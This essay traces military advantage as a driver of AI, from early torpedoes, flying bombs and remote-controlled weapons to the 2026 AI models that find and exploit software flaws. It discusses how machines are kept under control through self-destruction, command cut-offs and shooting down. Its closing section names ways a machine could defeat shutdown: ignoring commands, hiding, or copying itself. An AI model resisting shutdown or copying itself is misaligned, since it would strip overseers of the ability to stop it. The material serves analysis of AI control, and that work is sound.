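# Military advantage as a driver of AI development, from early robot weapons to cyber-weapons

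## The three claims and the terms they depend on

Since the nineteenth century, states have paid for machines that act without a person on board, mostly to gain a military advantage. These machines now include software as well as vehicles and bombs. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing concerned with tasks that normally take human judgement, is used in both.

An early example is the Kettering Bug, an unmanned flying bomb that the Dayton-Wright Airplane Company was building in Ohio in 1918. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Kettering Aerial Torpedo "Bug"*, preset pneumatic and electrical controls steadied the Bug and guided it toward a target. After a fixed time, a circuit closed and shut off the engine, the wings came off, and the Bug fell to earth, where its 180 pounds of explosive went off on impact. The company built fewer than 50 before the war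 ended, and none saw combat.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can write, reason and operate a computer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that, when a user instructed it to, the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The model is a file of numbers that can be used repeatedly, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies as they have computers for.

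Three claims connect the bomb to the model:

1. The search for military advantage drives the development of AI.
2. Early machines stayed under human command because people could shut them down or destroy them.
3. Cyber-weapons, meaning software that damages, disrupts or takes control of an opponent's computers, shorten the timeline for AI.

All three claims are plausible, but none is precise enough to test as worded, because the terms "drives", "because" and "timeline" can each mean more than one thing.

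### Military advantage as a driver

The claim that military advantage drives AI could mean that armed forces started the research, that they pay for most of it now, or that rivalry between states speeds it up. The history could support one of these claims and not the others. A defence ministry might have funded the early work and later spent far less than private investors. It might also spend little and still affect the pace, if fear of a rival leads its government to remove obstacles for companies.

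In international relations, security competition is rivalry in which states seek military strength because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. It can arise without an aggressor, since a state that wants only to be left alone still has a reason to arm if it cannot tell whether its neighbour wants the same. When one state's defensive steps make others less safe and they respond in kind, the result is a security dilemma. American policy on autonomous weapons reflects similar reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that senior defence officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, but have said that it may be "compelled" to do so if its competitors do.

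That is evidence of how officials justify a weapon, not of who pays for AI or why. Research that began with military money and stalled when the money stopped, or AI spending that jumped after a rival's military advance, would better support the claim. Large advances that companies funded for commercial reasons and armed forces bought afterwards would count against it.

Current spending gives some support to both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run AI systems. Building one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), follows the budget of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The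 group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. However, Congress may not grant the full request, and buying drones does not necessarily advance AI. Bondar and Mande complain that the Pentagon is moving fast on drones while the software to coordinate them lags behind.

Mythos Preview does not fit the claim well. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to break into software, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, a capability that any military would want was a by-product of general commercial development and did not require military demand. Military demand could still have a large effect on what governments and companies do with the capability now that it exists, which is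 a weaker version of the claim and easier to defend.

### Command over machines

The claim about shutdown depends on who controls a machine while it runs, and people use the terms for this control loosely. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security article, says that writers routinely conflate the categories of autonomous weapon and that this confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

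A vacuum cleaner can show the main differences. Under **remote control**, a person steers the machine from a distance while it runs. Someone on the sofa drives the cleaner with a handset, and the cleaning stops when they put the handset down. An **automatic** machine follows a fixed sequence or responds to a simple trigger. An automatic cleaner crosses the room in strips, backs away whenever its bumper touches something, and switches off after twenty minutes, whether or not the carpet is clean. An **autonomous** machine selects for itself what to act on. An autonomous cleaner finds and picks up whatever its sensors register as dirt, which could include an earring. It continues until they register a clean floor, even if the owner who started it has left the house.

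The Bug was an automatic weapon system, comparable to the cleaner that runs in strips. A contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it, is another. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. The US Department of Defense's official definition is almost the same. With such a weapon, the object taken by mistake is a fishing boat or an ambulance instead of an earring.

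As the defence analyst Scharre pointed out in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), much of the confusion comes from using "autonomous" for three separate properties. The first is how the machine relates to its operator. It may stop and wait for a person, run while a person watches and can step in, or run with nobody able to intervene. The second is how complex the machine is, and some engineers keep the word "autonomous" for systems that learn or behave in ways nobody could predict from their code. The third is the task. A mine and a toaster both work by a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once set, but the mine kills people. Scharre therefore argues that calling a machine "autonomous" means nothing until one names the task. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous in finding its way but not in choosing its destination, which a passenger has picked.

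In arguments about weapons, a machine's relationship to its operator matters most, and a machine can be autonomous in that respect without being clever. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. The first of these systems came decades before today's AI models.

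The models differ from hand-programmed machines in how people make and run them. A programmer wrote every rule in the automatic cleaner and could eventually trace a wrong turn to the rule that caused it. Developers of a modern AI model instead write a training procedure, and the model learns patterns from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the inner workings of the resulting models remain poorly understood. The models are also general, so one system can summarise a document, write a program and look for flaws in other people's programs.

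They also run as copies. Carlini and colleagues put a piece of software in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

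Copying also makes it harder to say what counts as a weapon. Bondar and Mande argue that the software that picks targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon. They have a point that matters for control, because shooting down a drone leaves the software running.

The first claim to test is whether early machines stayed under command because people could shut them down or destroy them. Hardly anyone disputes that they stayed under command, but the reason may be that they could do so little. A machine that flies straight for a few minutes and then falls does not threaten the authority of the people who launched it, even if it has no off switch. Cases in which operators stopped a machine that would otherwise have kept doing something they did not want would support the claim. Evidence against it would include machines that nobody could stop after launch but that still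 never did more than their makers intended.

The Bug tends to support the rival explanation. Its controls were preset, so its crew could not control it after launch, and it destroyed itself because it was a bomb, not because anyone had added the explosion as a safeguard.

For AI models, the answer depends on who holds the copies. Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview on computers under its control and can withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file of numbers that make up the model (the weights) for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such a model after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in 2026. AISI added that these measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat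 the more recent jumps in hacking ability of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Two meanings of "timeline"

People who say that cyber-weapons shorten the timeline may mean either of two things. Researchers forecasting AI usually mean the **development timeline**, the time until AI systems reach a given capability. Officials worried about an attack usually mean **decision time**, the time a state has to respond to a rival's new capability or attack. People can easily switch from one meaning to the other within an argument.

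Forecasts of the development timeline generally concern frontier models. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, and the date matters. Mythos Preview was at the frontier in April 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by 2 December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which testers stage attacks.

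AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by a little under three, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one.

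These figures show how fast AI is improving at hacking, but not whether cyber-weapons are a cause of the improvement. The claim about timelines depends on cyber-weapons being a cause.

Decision time needs other measurements. When a software maker announces a flaw and issues a fix, everyone who runs the software has to install the fix before an attacker works out how to use the flaw. Attackers used to need weeks to produce a working exploit, a method of using the flaw to gain access or control. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported research by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview did it in hours. Finding flaws also takes less skill than it used to. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience spent six hours with two free AI models and found a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on that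 more than 40,000 websites use.

Events in the spring of 2026 show how closely development timelines and decision time can be linked. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking ability. About four weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was already close, and asked how much time that left for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and security companies to strengthen their defences. Axios went from Anthropic's estimate of a development timeline to a worry about decision time, which is reasonable here because the defenders were counting on the competitor being slow.

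Decision time does not always rise and fall with the development timeline. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the development timeline would stretch out indefinitely, but decision time would stay short because existing models could still turn a newly announced flaw into an exploit within hours. Progress could also speed up in a way that helps defenders most. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single automated run that confirmed and patched 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, each of which let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 a flaw. If patches like these reach users quickly enough, faster AI development could leave states with more time to respond to an attack. However, the people who run hospitals and power stations still have to install the patches, which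 takes longer than writing them.

The two versions of the claim therefore need different tests. The decision-time version can be tested by comparing how long attackers take to exploit a flaw with how long defenders take to close it. It fails if defenders have sped up as much as attackers. The development-timeline version needs evidence that governments or companies put more money, people or computing power into AI because of what it can do in cyber operations, or that work on hacking made AI better at other things. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product of general progress, which would suggest that advances in AI mostly drive cyber-weapons, rather than the reverse. Alarm about cyber-weapons might even slow the spread of AI. In May 2026, Anthropic was letting only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview.

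## Early remote-controlled and self-guided weapons, 1866 to 1945

Fifty years before the Kettering Bug, navies were already buying torpedoes, unmanned weapons that corrected their own course. The torpedo began as a way to break a blockade, in which a strong fleet waited outside an enemy's harbour and trapped the ships inside. Giovanni de Luppis, a retired Austrian naval officer, wanted to attack the blockading fleet without sending a crew. He designed a clockwork boat packed with gunpowder, which an observer on shore would steer by pulling on ropes.

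As Burke (2017) recounts in *Torpedoes and Their Impact on Naval Warfare*, De Luppis took the idea in 1864 to Robert Whitehead, an English engineer who ran a factory at Fiume on the Adriatic. They built a full-size version, which was slow and hard to steer, and Whitehead concluded that a warship's guns would easily sink it. He decided to send the explosive under water instead, where gunners could not see it and a hole in the hull would do the most damage. The torpedo had to steer itself because an operator on shore could not see it either.

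### Keeping a torpedo at the right depth

Whitehead's prototype torpedo of 1866 was about 12 feet long, ran on compressed air and carried 18 pounds of explosive about 200 yards at 6 knots. Its main fault was that it could not hold a steady depth, and it sometimes skimmed along the surface or dived into the mud.

Water pressure rises with depth, so Whitehead had fitted a valve with the sea pressing on one side and a spring on the other. When the torpedo ran too deep, the water compressed the spring and a linkage tilted the rudder to bring it up. When it ran too shallow, the spring expanded and the linkage tilted the rudder the other way. The torpedo kept overshooting the intended depth. In trials in October 1868, about half the torpedoes passed beneath a ship anchored 700 yards away, but only 16% were at the right depth to hit it.

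Whitehead solved the problem with a pendulum, which swung when the torpedo's nose tipped up or down and moved the rudder to correct the tilt. According to Burke, it cut the depth error to six inches either way. Whitehead called the device "The Secret" and made the few specialists who learned how it worked swear not to reveal it.

A simplified equation shows why the pendulum helped. Let *e* be the torpedo's distance below its set depth, *θ* the upward angle of its nose and *v* its speed. The amount of upward rudder is then roughly:

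*rudder = a·e − b·θ*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the springs and levers. The first term represents the effect of the valve, which on its own would keep pushing the nose up until the torpedo reached the right depth. The torpedo would still be climbing at that point, so it would overshoot. The second term represents the effect of the pendulum. For small angles, *e* changes at a rate of about *−vθ*, so the tilt indicates how fast the torpedo is rising or sinking, and the rudder starts to level it off before it reaches the right depth. Engineers now call this damping, and Whitehead had a working version decades before the theory behind it was developed.

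US Navy lieutenant W. J. Sears, in *A General Description of the Whitehead Torpedo*, described a later model that carried about 220 pounds of explosive about 850 yards at 28 knots. This model had a gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing the same way when the machine around it turns. If the torpedo drifted off course, the angle between the wheel's axis and the hull changed, and a small air-powered engine moved the vertical rudders to steer the torpedo back. A separate gear shut off the main engine after a preset distance.

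Austria's navy wanted exclusive rights to Whitehead's torpedo, but the 1866 war with Prussia had emptied the treasury, so it settled for a contract that let him sell to others. The Royal Navy paid £15,000 for similar rights in 1871. Over the last three decades of the century, Whitehead's company sold thousands of torpedoes to almost every naval power, and British strategists gave up on close blockades before the weapon had played a major part in any large battle. Burke says torpedoes destroyed almost 50 million tons of shipping in the two world wars, but his book has no references.

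### Flying bombs

Elmer Sperry, an American maker of gyroscopes, first put one in an aeroplane in 1909 to make flying safer for pilots. *A Look At Military Robots* (Maddison, 2016) describes how Sperry later coupled gyroscopes to the flight controls, and how in 1915 the inventor Peter Hewitt saw that an aircraft able to fly itself could carry a bomb. The US Navy hoped to use such aircraft against German submarines and their bases from up to 160 kilometres away.

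Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, notes that the Naval Consulting Board recommended $50,000 for Sperry's project eight days after the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and that the Navy Secretary approved $200,000 the following month. The controls worked fairly well in seaplanes with a pilot on board to take off and land, but mostly failed without one. The aircraft maker Curtiss delivered five purpose-built flying bombs. Of 12 Navy-Sperry tests that Werrell counts, only one worked properly, a flight of 1,000 yards in March 1918. In October 1918 the team launched an unmanned seaplane with its distance gear set to 14,000 yards, but the gear malfunctioned, and observers last saw the plane flying straight and level out over the Atlantic. The Navy cancelled the work in 1922.

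The Army got the idea from the Navy. General George Squier, the Army's chief signal officer, watched a Sperry test in November 1917 and wanted a cheaper version for the Western Front. *Twenty-Five Years Ahead of Its Time* (Taint, 2018) uses the project's logs and letters to reconstruct what followed. Charles Kettering, who had invented the electric starter for cars, set out to build a weapon that cost about as much as a large artillery shell but went further. He aimed for a 200-pound bomb, a range of 50 miles and a price of $575 each.

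A flight of the Bug was supposed to go like this:

1. The crew pointed a launching track at the target, measured the wind and set a counter for the distance.
2. The Bug ran down the track on a dolly and took off under its own power.
3. A gyroscope from Sperry gave it a fixed direction to fly in.
4. A barometer sensitive to changes of a few feet told the controls whether it was too high or too low.
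5. Suction from the engine worked a set of bellows, which moved the control surfaces to correct any error. The wings sloped upwards to keep the Bug from rolling over, since it had no ailerons, the hinged flaps that normally do this.
6. When the counter reached its setting, it cut the engine and released the wings, and the body fell with the bomb inside.

Accounts differ on how the counter worked. Smithsonian magazine's *Unmanned Drones Have Been Around Since World War I* describes it as counting turns of the engine. Werrell describes a small propeller in the airstream driving a standard cash-register counter, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force describes a cut-off after a set time. All three methods share a weakness because they estimate how far the Bug has moved through the air rather than over the ground.

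The crew therefore had to correct for wind. For a target at distance *D*, an airspeed *V* and a headwind *w*, the distance to set was:

*D × V / (V − w)*

Suppose a Bug flew at 60 miles an hour into a headwind of 10 miles an hour, towards a target 50 miles away. It would cover the ground at 50 miles an hour and take an hour to arrive, so the counter had to allow for 60 miles of travel through the air. If the headwind then rose to 15 miles an hour, the Bug would still fly for an hour but come down five miles short, because it could not detect the change.

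The Bug's test flights usually failed for reasons other than wind. On 14 September 1918 it flew about 100 feet and crashed. On 2 October it flew for nine seconds and scattered the watching officers. Two days later it was meant to level off at 1,000 feet, but it climbed to about 10,000 and flew in circles. Kettering told the Army to "let the thing stay up there" and left. It ran out of fuel and came down near Xenia, about 25 miles away, where local farmers went looking for the pilot. On 22 October a Bug finally flew straight for 520 yards and landed where it should have.

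Werrell counts seven successes in 24 attempts with the Bug, with two in six at Dayton, one in four on Long Island and four in fourteen in Florida in 1919. That count may be generous, since Lieutenant Colonel Bion Arnold, the officer in charge, conceded after the Dayton tests that everything had worked perfectly on only one flight. The longest successful flight covered 16 miles and ended with engine trouble. Arnold had been thinking of 10,000 to 100,000 Bugs, but Werrell counts only 20 finished when the war ended, while Hill Air Force Base's *Science at War* gives 45.

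Germany's V-1, which first hit London in June 1944, worked much like the Bug. A magnetic compass and a gyroscope held its course, a barometric device held its height, and a small propeller measured the distance flown. After the propeller had made a preset number of turns, two small charges locked the rudder and elevators and released flaps on the tail that tipped the missile into a dive. The V-1 was much faster than the Bug and carried a far larger warhead about 150 miles. The German air force was short of aircraft and crews by 1942, and the V-1 also let it keep bombing Britain.

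The V-1 was accurate enough to hit a city some of the time. In German tests in late 1944, only 31% of 258 missiles met the air force's standard of success, which at a range of 225 kilometres meant landing within 30 kilometres of the aiming point. Because the V-1 sent nothing back and the Germans had little aerial reconnaissance, they relied on agents in London to report where it fell. The British had captured those agents and used them to report that the missiles were overshooting, which encouraged the Germans to shorten the range. The average V-1 landed about four miles south-south-east of Tower Bridge, the aiming point, while German plots based on the agents' reports showed it on target.

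Germany built about 30,000 V-1s and fired 10,492 at Britain. Guns, fighters and balloons brought down 3,957. About 2,400 reached the London area, where they killed 6,184 civilians. Germany fired thousands more at targets on the continent, mainly Antwerp, killing another 4,700 people. A British wartime study estimated that the campaign cost the Allies almost four times what it cost Germany. Werrell thinks the ratio was closer to three to one when all the German costs are included. He still doubts that the campaign was a sensible use of German resources, since Germany, unlike the Allies, could not afford the expense.

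### Control by radio and cable

The flying bombs described so far had no operator after launch. The inventor Nikola Tesla had shown an alternative in 1898, when he steered a battery-powered boat about a metre long by radio at an exhibition in New York. The boat could not sense its surroundings, so Tesla watched it and sent the commands. He said he could easily build a larger one, fill it with dynamite and steer it into an enemy ship, but no navy adopted the idea. From 1912 Tesla worked with the inventor Jack Hammond on radio-controlled torpedoes, which the US Navy tested between 1914 and 1916 and then abandoned.

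Interest in radio control grew after self-guided machines had disappointing results. The Army's final report on the Bug, by Lieutenant James Doolittle, concluded that the ideal aerial torpedo "must be radio controlled". In 1922 Sperry's son Lawrence used radio to guide aircraft to targets 30, 60 and 90 miles away, with safety pilots on board, and collected a $20,000 bonus from the Army. An Army engineering chief pointed out that another aircraft had to fly within about a mile of the flying bomb all the way to the target. The Army wanted a person in control again to make the bomb more accurate, but this also put that person back in danger.

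Soviet engineers fitted ordinary tanks with radio equipment so that they could attack fortifications without exposing a crew. An operator followed each of these "teletanks" in a second tank, 500 to 1,500 metres behind, and could send 16 to 24 different commands, switching to a second frequency if the enemy jammed the first. Some teletanks could deliver an explosive charge of up to 700 kilograms. Soviet factories made 162 tanks of the main type, including the control tanks. The Red Army used teletanks in the Second World War, but they remained a small part of its tank force.

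The German Goliath was a tracked demolition charge about the size of a large trunk. Its operator steered it with a joystick through a cable up to 650 metres long. Two wires in the cable controlled movement, and a third detonated the 60 or 100 kilograms of explosive. Germany built more than 7,500, but Maddison considers the Goliath a failure. It was expensive, moved at only 10 kilometres an hour and got stuck on rough ground. The operator had no view from the vehicle, and cutting the cable stopped it.

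Television let operators steer a drone they could not see directly. The US Navy's TDR-1 assault drone was a twin-engined aircraft carrying a television camera. Its operator flew in another plane miles away, watching the picture and steering by radio. A radar altimeter, which measures height above the surface directly, made low flying more practical. In a test in April 1942, an operator 30 miles away flew an earlier drone into a moving raft. The Navy used 46 TDR-1s in combat in the Solomon Islands in September and October 1944, and 29 reached their targets. Of the other 17, nine had mechanical faults, five lost their television picture and three were shot down by Japanese guns.

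That was a far better record than the Bug's, but Admiral Ernest King had already cancelled the programme on 8 September, almost three weeks before the first combat mission. By then the Navy's aircraft carriers were already defeating the Japanese fleet, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, saw no need for an untried weapon. The Navy had at one point planned for 2,000 drones but ended up with about 200.

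### Torpedoes that followed sound

In 1943 Germany and the United States both began using torpedoes that homed on noise. Underwater microphones on the torpedo picked up the sound of a ship's propellers, and the controls kept turning the torpedo toward the side where the sound was louder until it struck something. German submarines fired theirs mainly at the warships guarding convoys. American and British aircraft dropped an American type, the Mark 24, where a submarine had just dived. Both kinds sank vessels, and Allied ships soon began towing noisemakers to draw the German torpedoes away.

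The definition of an autonomous weapon is awkward to apply to the acoustic torpedo because it depends on who selects the target. Nobody steered the torpedo after launch, and its course depended on noise in the water. It could home in on a decoy or a ship the submarine's crew had never seen. It could also return to the submarine that had fired it, so designers added safeguards to prevent this.

However, a person had usually chosen the target already. A captain who fired at a particular escort had decided to attack it, and the microphones only helped the torpedo follow the escort as it turned. Current US Defense Department policy similarly treats a homing weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected.

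I think the answer depends on how many ships were within range of the torpedo's microphones. If there was only one, the torpedo tracked a target that a person had picked. If there were several, it might settle on any of them, depending on how loud the sound was at each microphone. Whether the torpedo met the definition could therefore change from one day to the next. The V-1 flew 150 miles alone but never met the definition, because it didn't select a target and came down at the end of its count.

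### Built for war and made possible by war

Nearly all of these machines were designed as weapons from the start, which supports the claim that military advantage drove the work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a weapon may still depend on parts, money and ideas from outside the military.

Many of the parts in these weapons had civilian origins. Sperry's stabiliser began as a safety device for pilots. Kettering took pieces for his prototype from his own pipe organ and player piano, then hired a New York maker of keyboard instruments to produce the bellows. His engine builder came from the car industry. Paul Schmidt, an independent inventor, began working in 1928 on the pulsejet, the simple engine that later powered the V-1. He had a patent three years before he proposed a flying bomb. The bicycle maker Schwinn built the steel frames for the TDR-1.

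War mostly supplied money and urgency, and both could disappear quickly. Work on the Bug stopped on the day of the Armistice. The Army's contracts had guaranteed Kettering's companies their costs plus a 12.5% profit, but the main reward would have been a large production order. Once that prospect was gone, Kettering asked to be released from the project. *Automating Violence* (McKinnon, 2022) finds that the designers also had private motives, including hope of profit and fear for relatives at the front.

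McKinnon also disputes that usefulness in battle explains the appeal of drones. He argues that American planners wanted to replace pilots because pilots died, and later because they could be captured or refuse to fight, and that these worries kept planners interested despite repeated technical failures. That fits the early enthusiasm for the Bug. The day after its runaway flight to Xenia, Squier compared it to the invention of gunpowder. However, saving pilots is itself a military advantage, especially for a country losing them faster than it can train them, so McKinnon's argument mostly broadens the military motive.

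The cancellations are harder to explain by the pursuit of military advantage alone. Britain tested a flying bomb called the Larynx in the late 1920s, and one flew 112 miles and landed five miles from its target. The Royal Air Force cancelled the project in 1936 because the weapon was too expensive and too inaccurate, even though Germany was rearming. The US Army went back to Kettering for a new flying bomb as war approached, then cancelled that in 1943. Armed forces wanted an advantage throughout, but they compared each machine with the bombers, guns and ships they could buy instead, and usually chose those.

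A rival's success could change that calculation within days. On 12 July 1944, about a month after the first V-1s landed in England, 2,500 pounds of salvaged V-1 parts left Britain for an airfield in Ohio. Engineers there built their first copy within three weeks. The US Army Air Forces ordered 1,000 before the end of the month. By January 1945 their commander, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who had worked on the Bug as a young colonel, was asking for 75,000 more. The War Department objected because the plan would have taken a quarter of the Allied shipping for Europe and reduced the supply of bombs and artillery. American factories had delivered about 1,385 when production ended in September 1945, and none had reached combat.

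## Shutdown and destruction as means of control

Nobody could recall a V-1 after it left its ramp. The launch crew had no need to, because the missile carried fuel for one trip and exploded at the end of it. That is the simplest of five ways in which people have kept unmanned machines under control:

1. The machine uses itself up, by exploding or running out of fuel.
2. It becomes harmless by itself after a set time or event (self-neutralisation).
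3. An operator orders it to stop, or to blow itself up (command destruct).
4. It follows stored instructions for what to do when contact with its operator fails (lost-link behaviour).
5. Somebody shoots it down.

One machine can have several of these protections, and shooting it down is usually the last resort.

### Limits built into the machine

Most early unmanned weapons could make only one trip. *Crash Course* (Merlin, 2013), a NASA book on drone accidents, describes the military drones of the First World War and after as crude machines that their designers never expected to recover. Destroying a weapon on its only trip is a reliable form of control as long as it explodes when it should. A torpedo that misses, or a mine that breaks away from its anchor, still carries its explosive and can sink the next ship it hits.

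Governments tried to deal with this problem at a peace conference in The Hague in 1907. They signed a convention on naval mines, Hague Convention VIII, which the U.S. State Department reprints. Article I forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings
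- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

An anchored mine can meet the rule by using the pull of its mooring cable. While the cable is taut, it holds a switch closed against a spring. If the cable snaps, the spring opens the switch and the mine can no longer fire. A torpedo can have a valve that lets in water at the end of its run and sinks it.

According to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), the convention took effect on 26 January 1910. But it had large gaps. It applied only if every state in a war had joined it. States whose mines fell short of its requirements had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. A legal article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention has still influenced customary law,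 the rules that bind states because states generally follow them. The convention also doesn't cover modern mines that react to a ship's noise or magnetism without touching it.

Land mines can stay dangerous for decades after a war. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) restricts them, and some of its strictest rules concern anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance by artillery, rocket or aircraft. These mines are hard to clear because the soldiers who scatter them know only roughly where they land. Each one must therefore have a self-destruction mechanism. In case that fails, it must also have a backup, called self-deactivation, which stops the mine working once a part it needs, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. The Protocol uses the separate term "self-neutralization" for a mechanism that disables a mine without destroying it.

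If an army fires 1,000 of these mines into a valley, the Protocol allows no more than 10%, or 100 mines, to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in a thousand, or a single mine, may still work. If 100 mines are left after 30 days and none blows up late, flat batteries have to disable at least 99 of them.

More generally, let *f* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and *b* the share of those in which the backup fails too. The limit is then:

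*f × b ≤ 0.001*

If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct (*f* = 0.1), the most that the Protocol allows, the backup can fail no more than 1% of the time (*b* = 0.01). If only 2% fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail 5% of the time. Either way, one mine in a thousand stays live, so an army that scattered a million mines would leave 1,000 live ones behind. These limits are standards for how manufacturers design and build mines, and a bad batch could fail more often. A mine that the backup has deactivated by letting its battery run flat also still contains its explosive.

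The figures do not apply to anti-vehicle mines that an army delivers from a distance. The Protocol requires these to have self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". Governments could also delay applying the figures to older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the Protocol took effect in December 1998. The United Nations lists 107 parties to the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

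Another exception lets an army hand-lay anti-personnel mines that have no timer if it fences and marks the area and keeps soldiers watching it. The army must also clear the mines before it leaves, unless it hands the area to another force that accepts the same duties. Built-in limits matter most where nobody will be watching, which is also why some malware writers give their programs an expiry date.

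### Signals, stored instructions and gunfire

Stopping a machine on command requires a link to it and a device on board that acts on the signal. American engineers built such a system after the Second World War, when the Army launched captured German V-2 rockets from White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. A V-2's motor drove it upwards for about a minute, and then the rocket coasted. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020) explains that the crew set the rocket's course before launch and could not correct it in flight, so a rocket with a steering fault could easily leave the range. The engineers added a receiver that cut off the fuel on a radio signal from the ground.

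Cutting the fuel does not stop a rocket in the air. It carries on like a thrown stone, and its speed largely determines how far it goes. If a rocket has speed *v* and climbs at an angle *θ* when the motor stops, then, ignoring air resistance and the height it has already gained, it travels a distance of:

*v² sin(2θ) / g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter, so an early signal could keep a rocket within the range, but a signal sent after the motor had burned out would have no effect.

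The cut-off worked several times in 1946. On 16 April the first V-2 to fly at White Sands went off course because a steering vane in its exhaust had broken, and the cut-off ended its powered flight after 19 seconds. On 22 August another turned west just after take-off and flew level until the operators stopped the motor. On 7 November a rocket gyrated violently, then levelled off at 300 feet. The operators waited until it had passed the camp before cutting the fuel, and it came down inside the proving ground.

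These flights are good evidence that shutdown kept some machines under control. Each rocket was heading somewhere its operators did not want it to go, and they brought it down with a signal.

Later missiles had more thorough devices. On the Hermes A3B, which the Army tested in 1954, a radio command set off a small guillotine inside the missile. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum, the blade cut a control line to a valve in the propulsion system, which ended the thrust. It also cut the power to the motors that moved the fins, so the missile could no longer stay steady.

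Explosives on board can serve the same purpose, but they can also go off by accident. Some V-2s carried TNT to break them apart on the way down, so that the instruments would land more gently. On 14 June 1951, a short circuit set off one rocket's charges when it had risen about six inches, and it fell back and blew up. Some Soviet teletanks also carried charges, but these were for use against the enemy and are not evidence that crews destroyed teletanks to prevent their capture.

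Lost-link behaviour is what a drone does when no signal can get through. A modern drone's computer keeps checking for contact with the operator. If contact is missing for a set time, the computer switches to a route the crew loaded earlier, which typically takes the drone back towards its base or has it circle until contact returns. Germany's Goliath had a much cruder version, in which cutting the cable stopped the vehicle. Stored instructions work only if the aircraft is in good enough condition to follow them.

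Shooting down a machine works even if it does not respond to commands, but it requires an armed aircraft or gun within range, a crew that can find the target, and a weapon accurate enough to hit it.

### Four conditions for stopping a machine

Self-destruction timers and empty fuel tanks work even if nobody is paying attention. Orders and gunfire work only under four conditions:

1. People notice in time that something is wrong.
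2. The order reaches the machine and takes effect.
3. The machine cannot resist the order or copy itself.
4. Its owners can afford to lose it.

If a machine will do harm in *T* seconds, people can prevent the harm only if they see the fault, decide what to do and get a signal through in less than *T* seconds. They may fail to notice a fault even when they have weeks, as the Germans failed to notice that their V-1s were falling short of central London.

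A shutdown order works only if the machine can still carry it out. A receiver without power cannot act on the signal, and a motor that has already burned out cannot be cut off. Similarly, shooting a machine down works only if the missile hits it.

Resisting shutdown or destruction would include ignoring a valid command, hiding, or dodging an interceptor. A weapon that copied itself to other machines would also defeat shutdown, because stopping one machine would leave the others running. None of the weapons in this section could do any of these things deliberately.

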